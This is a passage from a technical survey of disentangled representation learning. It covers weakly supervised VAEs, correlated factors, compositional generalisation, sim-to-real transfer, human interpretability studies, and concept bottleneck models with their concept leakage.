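The practical method, Ada-GVAE, works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a distribution for every latent variable from each image in the pair.
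2. For each variable, the procedure calculates δ, the KL divergence between the two distributions.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest δ.
4. Variables below the threshold count as shared. For these, the procedure averages the two means and the two variances and uses the result for both images.
5. The decoder rebuilds both images, and the model trains on the β-VAE objective, summed over the pair.

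If the values of δ are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 6.1, the halfway threshold is 3.1, and only the last variable counts as changed. This rule can miss a small change beside a large one. If the lamp moves a long way and gives a δ of 6.1, a slight smile with a δ of 2.0 counts as shared. Locatello and colleagues nevertheless say that the rule always finds the right number of changes once the code is disentangled.

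In one study, 6,000 models trained on pairs of images from five data sets, including real photographs of a robot arm, were consistently better than 9,000 models trained on single images. The models trained on pairs were competitive even when complete labels were used to choose the best single-image models.

Choosing a model also required no labels, because reconstruction error on the pairs was a useful guide. For models trained on single images, none of the label-free measures tried had reliably identified the good ones. The method worked best when few factors changed within each pair.

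Correct annotations helped further. The original method, which treats every unnamed factor as shared, did worse when several factors changed but the annotation named only one. An annotator who writes "only the lighting differs" without noticing a slight smile would cause the same problem.

Locatello and colleagues paired real photographs of a robot arm, using the known factor values to make the pairs fit their model. Consecutive frames of a real video break the model's assumptions, because a joint's new angle is close to its old one instead of being redrawn independently. The factors in the experiments were also discrete, although the theorem assumes continuous ones. The experiments therefore show that the method works outside the theorem's conditions, at least when someone controls how the pairs are made.

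### Recovering factors in blocks

Comparisons that can't separate individual factors may still separate groups of them. A method recovers a block of factors if some part of the code is a one-to-one function of that block and depends on nothing else. For handwriting, the block could be style, made up of slant and thickness. We could then copy the style of a seven to a three, though no single variable would have to represent slant. The code with rotated sevens doesn't meet even this weaker condition, because it depends on the digit as well as the style.

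*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) proved this kind of result for images and altered copies of them, where the block is the content that the alterations leave unchanged. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to several simultaneous views that may each show only some of the factors. The paper proves that the information shared by any subset of the views can be recovered as a block, even if the factors influence one another. If one view shows a face and a lamp, and another shows the same face and a window, the face is such a block. More views with different overlaps can divide the factors into smaller blocks.

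While these results recover what stays the same, *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) recovers what changes. The data come from several environments, such as collections by different photographers, and the distributions of some factors differ between them. Several factors can change at once, and nobody has to know which ones.

The proof uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the latent variables. If two environments differ only in how the lighting is chosen, their scores differ only for the lighting and its direct causes. Training therefore reserves some variables for the changing block and penalises score differences in all the others. The theorem has two main conditions:

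- Every direct cause of a factor in the block must also be in the block. If photographers choose the lighting to suit a person's skin tone, the block must include skin tone.
- Together, the score differences must point in as many independent directions as there are factors in the block. This takes at least one changed environment per factor.

It also requires perfect reconstruction, independent samples and a known number of latent variables.

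Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on simulated images of a robot arm with six joints. Their first setting met much stricter conditions, under which an earlier theorem shows that each joint can be recovered separately. The method's squared error, averaged over the joints, was about 0.105. A supervised method had an error of 0.153 with labels for 1% of the data, 0.081 with 5% and 0.006 with all of it. Their method needs no labels during training, but they used 1,000 labelled samples afterwards to convert the latent variables into joint angles.

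The next experiment used videos that violated the theorem's conditions. Consecutive frames were similar, joints that should have stayed still moved slightly, and the code had more variables than there were joints. With 32 variables, the reserved block explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the penalty. The whole code explained 67%, down from 77% without the penalty, so concentrating the information in one block lost some of it.

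These figures measure how much information about the joint angles the block contains, but not whether the other variables contain it too. The images were much simpler than photographs because the lighting, background and camera positions never changed.

### Exact proofs and trained networks

The negative results hold for any amount of data. Each image has the same probability under the models with and without rotated sevens, so no number of images can distinguish the models. Sevetlidis's construction applies to any trained network without modification.

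The positive results assume conditions that training can only approximate. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the iVAE finds the right code in the limit of infinite data if training reaches the best possible value of the objective and the encoder can represent the true posterior. Their own encoder gives each latent variable an independent normal error, but the true posterior under a nonlinear decoder rarely has this form. Locatello and colleagues rely on the same result for β = 1, and list finite data and the use of the ELBO among the gaps between their theorem and their method. Shu and colleagues' guarantees require the model to match the data distribution exactly, and those of Acartürk and colleagues require perfect reconstruction.

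None of these theorems bounds how wrong a code can be when a network comes close to the ideal without reaching it. Fokkema and colleagues do prove how many labels are sufficient, but only when starting from a code that another method has already recovered.

For a particular trained network, these properties can instead be measured directly. Shu and colleagues define a consistency score that requires pairs of images known to share a factor, but not the factor's value. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the codes for that factor in these pairs to the same average in random pairs. If the squared difference between identity codes averages 0.2 for two photographs of the same person and 2.0 for random pairs, the score is 0.9.

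Ordinary photographs are enough for this test if the pairs vary in everything else. Testing whether the identity variable is also restrictive requires photographs of different people with the same lighting, pose and expression, which few collections contain.

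## 2019–2026: Tests with correlated factors, new combinations and real images

The factors in dSprites and Shapes3D are independent by design, but in photographs of people they usually aren't. Suppose a collection has 100 portraits, in which age and grey hair mostly occur together:

| | Dark hair | Grey hair |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 45 | 5 |
| Old | 5 | 45 |

An ordinary VAE has a factorised prior, meaning its latent variables are independent. If one variable controls age and another controls hair colour, the model has to generate the two independently. Half the people in the collection are old and half have grey hair, so each of the four combinations would make up 25% of the generated portraits, including young people with grey hair, who make up only 5% of the collection.

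A code that merges the factors fits better. Let z₁ stand for age and z₂ for whether the hair is typical of that age. Hair is typical for 90% of young people and 90% of old people, so z₁ and z₂ are independent and the model can reproduce the table exactly. For example, young people with dark hair make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of its portraits. The average log-probability of a combination rises from −1.39 to −1.02. But changing z₁ from young to old now also changes the hair colour.

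Labelling everyone's age wouldn't prevent this in M2, because its prior makes the label y and the residual code z independent. In the best fit, z again encodes whether the hair colour is typical for the person's age, so changing y from young to old would turn the hair grey.

### How correlation appears in the codes

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove a general version of this. They assume a factorised prior, dependent true factors, and a smooth, invertible map that turns the factors' distribution into the prior. Under these assumptions, only a code that mixes the factors can give the images their true probabilities. Mixed codes therefore fit the images better than separated ones when the factors are correlated, whereas the two fit equally well in the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

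A VAE might still separate the factors, because its encoder favours some codes over others. To find out, Träuble and colleagues drew training images from existing collections in a way that correlated two factors and left the rest independent. In one version of Shapes3D, the correlated factors were object size c₁ and viewing angle c₂. With both scaled to run from 0 to 1, their distribution was

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / (2σ²))

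A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.2, the largest object appears at the highest angle about 270,000 times as often as at the lowest.

The study covers 2,880 models trained without labels, using the same six methods as the earlier study of 12,600 models. The table gives their entanglement score, which measures how hard it is to tell two factors apart in the code, so lower is better. The last column gives the median for pairs of uncorrelated factors.

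| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Robot arm: two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets. On those two, the models separated factors less well even when the factors were uncorrelated, so there was probably less separation for correlation to reduce.

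Latent traversals on the strongly correlated Shapes3D images resembled the merged code for age and hair. One latent variable changed size and angle together, along the line of the correlation, and another moved them away from that line. Träuble and colleagues computed standard disentanglement scores over all the factors, but these did not reveal the problem because most factors were unaffected.

### Repairing the codes with labels or pairs

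Träuble and colleagues used a few labels to partly repair a trained model. They found the two latent variables that best predicted the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those variables to the factors' true values, and replaced the variables with the regression's predictions. At σ = 0.4, 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of other pairs. At σ = 0.2, 100 labels reduced it from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15.

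The linear repair works only if the model has confined the mixture to two latent variables. It can also fail for factors without a natural order, such as object colour, although replacing the regression with a small neural network helped in such cases.

Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, using a method from Locatello and colleagues. They kept the factors correlated, so if the viewing angle differed, it usually differed only slightly. These models separated the factors much better than models trained on single images, and often had a perfect DCI disentanglement score even under strong correlation.

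Pairs rule out the merged code for age and hair for the same reason that they rule out a rotated one. When only age changes, both of the code's variables change, because dark hair is typical of young people but not of old ones. But portraits that differ only in age are hard to find, since they would have to show the same person decades apart with the same hair, expression and lighting. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to produce pairs that differ only in an attribute such as a person's sex or race.

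### Requiring only that every combination is possible

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replace the assumption that factors are independent with the weaker assumption that their support is factorised. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. It is factorised if every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others, however rarely. The portraits meet this condition because none of the four cells is empty.

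Their penalty, called HFS, checks each pair of latent variables in a batch of images:

1. It lists every combination of the values that the two variables take in the batch.
2. For each combination, it finds the distance to the nearest code that an image actually has.
3. It takes the largest of these distances, a version of the Hausdorff distance between two sets.

For example, if a batch has the codes (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the combination (1, 0) is missing and the penalty is 1. Adding an image with the code (0.9, 0.1) lowers the penalty to 0.14. The training loss combines the sum of the penalties for all pairs of variables with a reconstruction loss, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code.

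If age and greyness vary gradually and every combination is possible, their values fill a square. Rotating the code by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, which leaves the corners of the surrounding box empty, so the penalty rises. However, the merged code for the 100 portraits also fills all four combinations, so the penalty can't detect it. Roth and colleagues rely on the usual tendencies of encoders and decoders to rule out such codes.

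The researchers trained models on correlated images and tested them on uncorrelated ones. The table shows how adding HFS to a β-VAE changed the median DCI disentanglement score, in percent. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm.

| Data set | No correlation | One correlated pair | One factor correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 70.7 → 91.2 | 71.6 → 80.9 | 38.0 → 63.5 |
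| dSprites | 32.2 → 49.9 | 9.5 → 19.7 | 11.4 → 15.8 |
| MPI3D | 25.6 → 32.8 | 20.5 → 28.4 | 11.8 → 16.1 |

HFS helped in every case. On the MPI3D robot images, the best version dropped the β-VAE's KL penalty. But the baseline scores were low, and a score of 16% on MPI3D still means that the latent code thoroughly mixes the factors.

The codes trained with HFS also made it easier to learn from few labels. On uncorrelated Shapes3D images, they improved a classifier's accuracy at predicting the factors, and the gain grew from 4% to 45% as labels became scarcer. Locatello and colleagues had earlier found no reliable benefit of this kind. HFS may also help in choosing a model without labels, because a lower penalty on the training images went with higher disentanglement scores on the test images, though this relationship was weaker when the factors were strongly correlated.

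### Combinations missing from training

One reason to separate factors is to handle new combinations of them. A model trained on photographs of smiles and of faces lit from the left should be able to generate a smiling face lit from the left, even if no training photograph shows both together.

Träuble and colleagues trained one of their models on Shapes3D images in which size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. The model's code mixed the two factors, but the model could still reconstruct combinations of them that were effectively excluded from training.

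Other experiments show that separating the factors isn't enough for generalisation. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) removed images from dSprites in three ways. In the mildest test, they removed only small ellipses at certain rotations in one corner, one of the 243 combinations produced by dividing each of the five factors into three ranges. In a harder test, they removed every image with a square in the right half, but kept other shapes there and squares on the left. In the hardest, they removed every image with a shape on the right.

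They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, whose codes ranged from mixed to well separated. All could reconstruct the small ellipses, but none could reconstruct squares on the right. Models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with better-separated codes drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

Montero and colleagues then made combining factors part of the task. The model received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. It learned well-separated codes but showed the same pattern of failures. The table gives the reconstruction error as negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

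| Removed from training | Error on training images | Error on removed images |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| All images combining certain values of some factors | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A whole range of one factor | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

**The decoder can fail by itself.** Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values, which form a perfectly separated code. Its overall error was lower, but it still couldn't draw the combination missing from training.

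**The encoder can fail too.** In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) took models that separated the factors well and examined their codes for combinations missing from training. For a square on the right, the code for position was usually correct, but the code for shape had moved toward values seen in training. They then trained encoders without a decoder, using the true value of every factor as labels. These encoders also made errors on the missing combinations, so even complete labels on the training images didn't teach them to recognise a familiar shape in a new place.

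Replacing the decoder with a more specialised one helped only in a simple case. When the images contained only circles, the encoder gave correct codes to circles in positions missing from training. It failed when the images contained both triangles and squares and one shape never appeared in the middle during training.

The models succeeded with some missing combinations. *Lost in Latent Space* distinguishes factors that affect separate parts of the image from factors that jointly determine the same pixels. Floor colour and wall colour in Shapes3D are separate, and the models could handle new combinations of them. Shape and position interact, because both determine whether a pixel is white. By this account, hair colour and background colour should be easy to recombine in portraits, while identity and lighting should be hard because both determine the shading of the same skin.

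*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) measured how well a classifier could predict shape and size from the code of a β-VAE. The scores below are adjusted so that guessing gives 0%.

| Data set | Property | Random test images | New combinations of shape and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 82% | 0% |
| dSprites | Size | 66% | 62% |
| Shapes3D | Shape | 96% | 33% |
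| Shapes3D | Size | 97% | 68% |
| MPI3D | Shape | 91% | 89% |
| MPI3D | Size | 77% | 4% |

These failures hardly show up on a random test set. The property that fails also depends on the dataset. It was mainly shape on dSprites and Shapes3D, as in the experiments of Montero and colleagues, but size on MPI3D.

The failures extend well beyond VAEs. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including methods that learn from pairs, image classifiers with complete labels, and large networks pretrained on other photographs. Each model had to predict the factor values of an image. About 30% of the images were for training, and the rest contained new combinations or new values of the factors.

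Accuracy generally fell with every type of supervision, and it fell most on real photographs of the robot arm. When a factor went beyond the range seen in training, the models tended to predict a value closer to the training average. For example, they underestimated the size of an unusually large object. But if only one factor was out of range, their predictions for the others usually remained accurate.

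Better-separated codes were associated with better predictions on these tests (correlation 0.63), but the models designed to separate factors still did worse overall than ordinary networks trained with labels. Schott and colleagues also checked whether the last step, a small network that predicts the factors from the code, was at fault. Given the true factors as input, this network explained more than 99% of the variance in every test, which suggests that the problem lies in the encoder.

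The models did better on Shapes3D, where they partly generalized to new combinations and to values between those seen in training, probably because the floor, walls and object stay in roughly the same places. Performance also dropped only slightly on faces that Schott and colleagues had generated with controlled amounts of smiling, age and blondness.

Several proposals change the form of the code. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) argues for representing each factor with a vector instead of a single number. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) uses codes that explicitly bind a property, such as colour, to its value, such as yellow. The same paper describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unclear, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls it an open debate.

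### From simulated to real images

Most of these tests use computer-drawn images, whose true factor values are known. Gondal and colleagues (2019) wanted photographs with known values, so they built a closed box in which a robot arm held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* describes the resulting collection, MPI3D, which has 1,036,800 photographs, one for every combination of seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour, and the positions of two joints.

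They also made two simulated versions with the same factors, one nearly indistinguishable from the photographs and the other deliberately crude. They trained 270 models with the six usual methods and compared their MIG scores within and across the versions.

Gondal and colleagues found that the learned codes transferred poorly from simulated images to photographs. Models did much better when trained and tested on the same version. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) found the same with a newer model, DEAR. The model's FactorVAE score was about 0.95 when it was trained and tested on the same kind of image, simulated or real, but between 0.49 and 0.56 when it was trained on one kind and tested on the other.

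The choice of method and settings transferred better. Gondal and colleagues picked the combination that did best in simulation and trained it on the photographs. It beat a randomly chosen model 72% of the time after selection on the realistic simulation and 78% after selection on the crude one, where 50% would mean no transfer. This is a practical use for simulated images, since their factor values are known without annotation. The study used only three random seeds per setting, so the apparent advantage of the crude simulation may be due to chance.

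Schott and colleagues repeated their tests on simulated MPI3D images and got results similar to those on the photographs, so real images are not necessarily harder than simulated images of the same kind of scene. They attribute the difficulty to the scene, in which objects rotate in three dimensions and hide parts of themselves. The factors in MPI3D are independent, as in dSprites, so good results on its photographs provide little evidence about how a method handles correlated factors.

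The microscope images that Nelson and colleagues used in 2026 are a more realistic test, because nobody controlled or recorded all the ways they vary. Rescaling the codes and applying ICA improved detection of all six disabled genes they tested. The area under the curve rose by 0.067 for EIF3H, from 0.682 to 0.749, but by only 0.012 for PLK1, which was already the easiest to detect.

ICA also concentrated the useful information in fewer variables. With the original codes, the most important quarter of the variables gave an area under the curve 16% higher than the remaining three quarters. The difference was 39% after rescaling and ICA, and 29% after rescaling and a random rotation. A biologist could therefore examine fewer variables but would still have to work out what each one represents.

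## 2020–2026: Whether people can read the factors, and what else the codes carry

Computing a disentanglement score doesn't involve a person, so the score can't establish whether anyone could work out what the latent variables do. It also misses any information a variable carries about factors that nobody recorded.

### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, measured how well people could use a code. A participant sees two images that the same decoder generated from different codes. The participant adjusts the first image's latent variables, using sliders for continuous variables and buttons for discrete ones, until the image matches the second. The screen shows the current percentage agreement, which must reach 90% on artificial data and 75% on MNIST. The participant may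 skip the question after 30 to 45 seconds. Someone who has learned that one slider rotates the shape and another enlarges it should succeed more often than someone who moves sliders at random.

Fifteen online participants did this on dSprites, and another fifteen on Sinelines, a set of artificial curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. Everyone worked with an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a decoder controlled by the true factors.

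| Data set | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions completed | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

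The models rank in the same order by completion rate as by both scores. This is encouraging for the scores, but the comparison is coarse because each data set has only three models, one of which is perfect by construction. The two VAEs have the same DCI disentanglement, but people found the dSprites VAE much harder. One participant noticed that two of its sliders moved the object diagonally. Even with a perfect code, people gave up on a quarter of the dSprites questions.

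The agreement also depends on which score is used. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports models with nearly perfect β-VAE scores on dSprites-like images, although only about two of the five factors looked well learned by eye.

The MNIST results are relevant to partial labels because one of the models, a β-TCVAE, had an additional variable trained on digit labels. Fifteen people tried each model. They completed 38% of the questions with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 51% with an InfoGAN, 62% with a β-TCVAE without the additional variable, and 73% with the β-TCVAE that had it. They also rated this last model easiest, with an average difficulty of 3.4, compared with 5.0 or more for the others.

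Some of the advantage comes from having a button for the digit, which all ten participants in a separate interview study mentioned. But the label also seems to have made the other sliders easier to read. In the unlabelled β-TCVAE, participants gave some sliders names like "6-7", because moving them turned one digit into another. In the labelled model, most names described style, such as rotation, width or thickness. Eight of the ten found these style sliders at least partly understandable, though nobody claimed to understand all of them.

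Doubling the number of continuous variables from five to ten hardly changed the completion rate of the labelled model (71%), but in the interviews, people's rating of how well they understood its sliders fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. So people can sometimes finish the task without knowing what the sliders mean. Ross and colleagues excluded online participants who solved none of the seven MNIST questions. They kept 88% of participants for the ten-variable labelled model but only 42% for the ten-variable autoencoder, so the real gap between the models is probably wider than the published one.

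*GANSlider* (2022) studied the number of sliders more closely by having 138 people match faces from StyleGAN2, a large GAN, using one to ten sliders. The sliders controlled unlabelled principal components of the GAN's code. Each additional slider raised the number of actions by about 19% and cut the odds of a better interpretability rating by about a third. The paper recommends at most three to five sliders, but notes that people may cope with more if the directions are easier to interpret. Of the 78 participants who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels on the sliders.

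*LatentGandr* (2026) reduces the number of sliders by computing separate principal components for each neighbourhood of similar images. On photographs of wild animals, six local components described the codes more accurately than eight global ones. But a slider learned in one neighbourhood may have a different effect in another.

### Concept bottleneck models

Besides letting people control a decoder through sliders, a labelled code can explain a decision, if the decision depends only on that code. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built classifiers this way. One network, g, predicts named concepts from an image, such as "bone spur" from a knee x-ray. A second network, f, predicts the target, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur, she can correct the concept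 and f will recompute the severity.

There are three ways to train the two networks:

- **Independent:** f learns from the annotators' concept values, and receives g's predictions only after training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising the target loss plus λ times the concept loss.

On 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.418 grades, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, the joint model misclassified 19.9%, the ordinary network 17.5%, and the independent model 24.0%.

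### How an accurate concept can carry a second message

Concept predictions are usually soft, meaning that they can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose everyone in a collection of portraits is smiling and half the people wear glasses. A network gives "smiling" a value of 0.9 for people without glasses and 0.8 for people with them, perhaps because the frames hide the creases around the eyes. Both values round to "smiling", so the predictions are perfectly accurate. But a classifier that uses this value can identify who wears glasses by putting a threshold at 0.85, while its explanation mentions only the smile, an effect called concept leakage.

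Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by giving the knee model only one concept at a time. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so the single number they used for the concept must have carried much more information than the concept itself. Independently trained models did about as well as the predictor given the true value.

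Margeloiu and colleagues also traced which pixels influenced each bird concept, and found that the prediction for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. They caution that such tracing methods may not suit bottleneck models. The labels could also explain the result, because all birds of a species had the same concept values in training, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts the wing pattern.

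Joint training uses f's errors to train g, which encourages g to pass on extra information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even without joint training. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and froze it. A second network then used the two soft values to classify MNIST digits as odd or even. The test images included no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were 0 for every image. Those values would allow only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

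This works because a soft value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it gets a higher value. The "4" values had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, and that component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled variable, similar to the residual code, for whatever the concepts leave out. They made a data set with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a target that was positive when at least two of the concepts were. The model had labels for two concepts and a free variable for the third. The free variable did not consistently learn the missing concept, and sometimes contained information about the labelled ones. Forcing the variables to be uncorrelated didn't prevent leakage either, because uncorrelated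 variables can still depend on each other.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the leak in the smile example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the target. Accuracy was high with soft values and fell to nearly 50% with rounded ones. But rounding may not prevent leaks when there are many concepts, because ten yes-or-no values can still distinguish 1,024 kinds of image. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about MNIST images.

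Leakage also interferes with corrections. In the smile example, a user who confirms the smile by raising 0.8 to 1 also erases the evidence of glasses. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting concepts in a leaky model can therefore lower its accuracy.

### Measuring leakage

Researchers now have several scores for leakage. The concept-to-label score, which *CBM-Bench* (2026) takes from work by Parisini and colleagues, compares a predicted concept c with its true value c*:

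CTL = max(0, [I(c; y) − I(c*; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, y is the target and H(y) is its entropy. If the target is whether someone wears glasses, the true smile label in the example contains no information about it, because the label is the same for everyone. The soft value determines the target completely, so the CTL is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do.

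*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs. The average CTL was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. A vector has more room for other information, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise says that such models tend to increase leakage. The lowest score was 0.002, for a design whose concepts leak almost nothing because it predicts the target from the image instead of from them. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model's decision depends on its concepts.

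The scores also miss some leakage. CTL covers only information about the target, so a smile variable that reveals the lamp angle scores zero if the target is unrelated to lighting. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage as accuracy beyond the best that true concepts allow. If the true concepts determine the target exactly, that score is zero however much information leaks. Estimating mutual information adds uncertainty. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their information-based measure depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it. They tested the measure mainly on artificial data.

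A more direct test is to destroy the meaning of the concepts and see whether the model still works. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* did this by scrambling the concept values obtained from CLIP. A classifier that relies on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance. The proposed model passed the paper's leakage tests, while an earlier design with continuous concept values leaked strongly.

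The extra information in a code is sometimes intended. In the CCVAE of Joy and colleagues, the continuous code for smiling is supposed to capture the width of the smile as well as its presence. A leakage score that compares this code with a yes-or-no label could count the width as leakage, but whether it is leakage depends on what the user means by "smiling".

### GlanceNets: alignment with a person's concepts

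Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) combined a concept bottleneck with a partially labelled VAE in *GlanceNets*. They call a code interpretable if it is aligned with factors that people understand. Alignment requires that fixing a factor fixes its latent variable, whatever the other factors do, and that the variable rises or falls steadily with the factor. A variable that numbers lamp positions in a jumbled order meets the first requirement but not the second.

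The code has a part z_c for the labelled concepts and a residual part. The decoder uses both parts, but the classifier sees only z_c, and it is linear, so each concept adds a fixed multiple of its value to the score of each class. For an image x of class y, training maximises

E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z_c)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y)) − γ R_s

The prior p(z|y) is a separate Gaussian for each class. R_s is the label loss that Locatello and colleagues used, computed only on images with concept labels.

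After training, the model also rejects an image as unfamiliar if its reconstruction error is too high or its code is too far from the centre of every class. Both thresholds are set so that 95% of the training images pass.

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottlenecks on dSprites, MPI3D and ten CelebA attributes, with concept labels on 1% to 100% of the training images. They measured alignment with a version of DCI disentanglement that uses a linear predictor. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as accurate in 14. On dSprites and MPI3D, alignment was very high with only 1% of the labels, though for dSprites that is nearly 6,000 images. On CelebA, both methods did poorly at 1%, and GlanceNets were clearly ahead, by almost 8%, only when every image had labels.

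The leakage tests used concepts that should be useless for the task. One repeated the odd-or-even test with the concepts "4" and "5". In the other, models learned the shape, size and rotation of dSprites objects near the centre of the image, then had to classify objects by position. The table gives accuracy rescaled so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

| Model | Odd or even | Position |
|---|---|---|
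| Concept bottleneck | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | close to 0% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from rejecting images unlike the training data. Without this step, the GlanceNet's code leaked at least as much as the ordinary bottleneck's, despite full concept labels in training. The model rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits and nearly all the displaced objects. The test then assigned rejected images a random answer, which brings the measured leakage close to zero by design. Rejecting unfamiliar images is sensible, but it leaves the information in the code and does not reduce leakage on familiar images.

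### Whose concepts the code should match

GlanceNets assume that some of the factors behind an image are the same as a person's concepts. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, by the same researchers a year later, drops this assumption and treats the person as a second observer with a separate vocabulary. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to most patients, so a code can be aligned for the doctor but not for the patient.

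They describe alignment as a game in which the person has a knob for each of their own concepts and watches how the code changes. If turning the "smile" knob moves one variable steadily and leaves the others alone, the person can safely call that variable "smile". If the person's concepts affect each other, turning one knob should move several variables. For someone who believes that ageing turns hair grey, the age knob should move the variables for both age and hair colour. Correlated factors are therefore not a defect in themselves, but the merged code for age and hair is a problem because a single variable changes both.

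The paper proves that an aligned code can't leak. Suppose a target depends only on factors outside the labelled concepts. If the concept variables contain no information about those factors, no classifier can use those variables to predict the target better than chance. The paper also asserts the converse, that a code without measured leakage contains nothing about the outside factors, but this doesn't follow. For instance, a smile variable could contain information about the background colour but be useless for predicting the lamp angle.

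The paper offers no new training method and no experiments. It says that existing scores don't suit concepts that influence each other, and that the missing ingredient is labels from the particular person who will read the explanation, which are expensive to collect. Public data sets and language models can supply labels more cheaply, but those labels may mix several people's meanings of the same word.

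### What a latent traversal leaves out

*Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) notes that latent traversals are still widely used to judge disentanglement. But a traversal doesn't use the encoder, so it can't show everything the encoder put into a variable. As with the swapped faces, the decoder may ignore identity information that leaked into the residual code, but a classifier given the code could still use it.

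Traversals are also a poor way to teach people what a variable does. Ross and colleagues gave other participants an image and traversals of one latent variable, and asked whether that variable was low, medium or high in the image. Results barely differed between the autoencoder, the VAE and the true factors. When example images replaced the traversals, people did better on Sinelines with the autoencoder (81%) than with the true factors (65%). Interviews suggest that participants matched pictures without trying to understand the variable. Some true factors were also hard to judge, since a rotation near zero looks the same as one near a full turn.

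Automating the inspection helps only partly. *Where and What?* adds up the visible change along each traversal, without using labels, on the assumption that interpretable variables produce simple changes. Across 1,800 dSprites models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.44 with DCI disentanglement. A model that ignores most factors can also have very simple traversals, so excluding models with four or fewer active variables raised the correlation to 0.72.

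### When factors explain a decision

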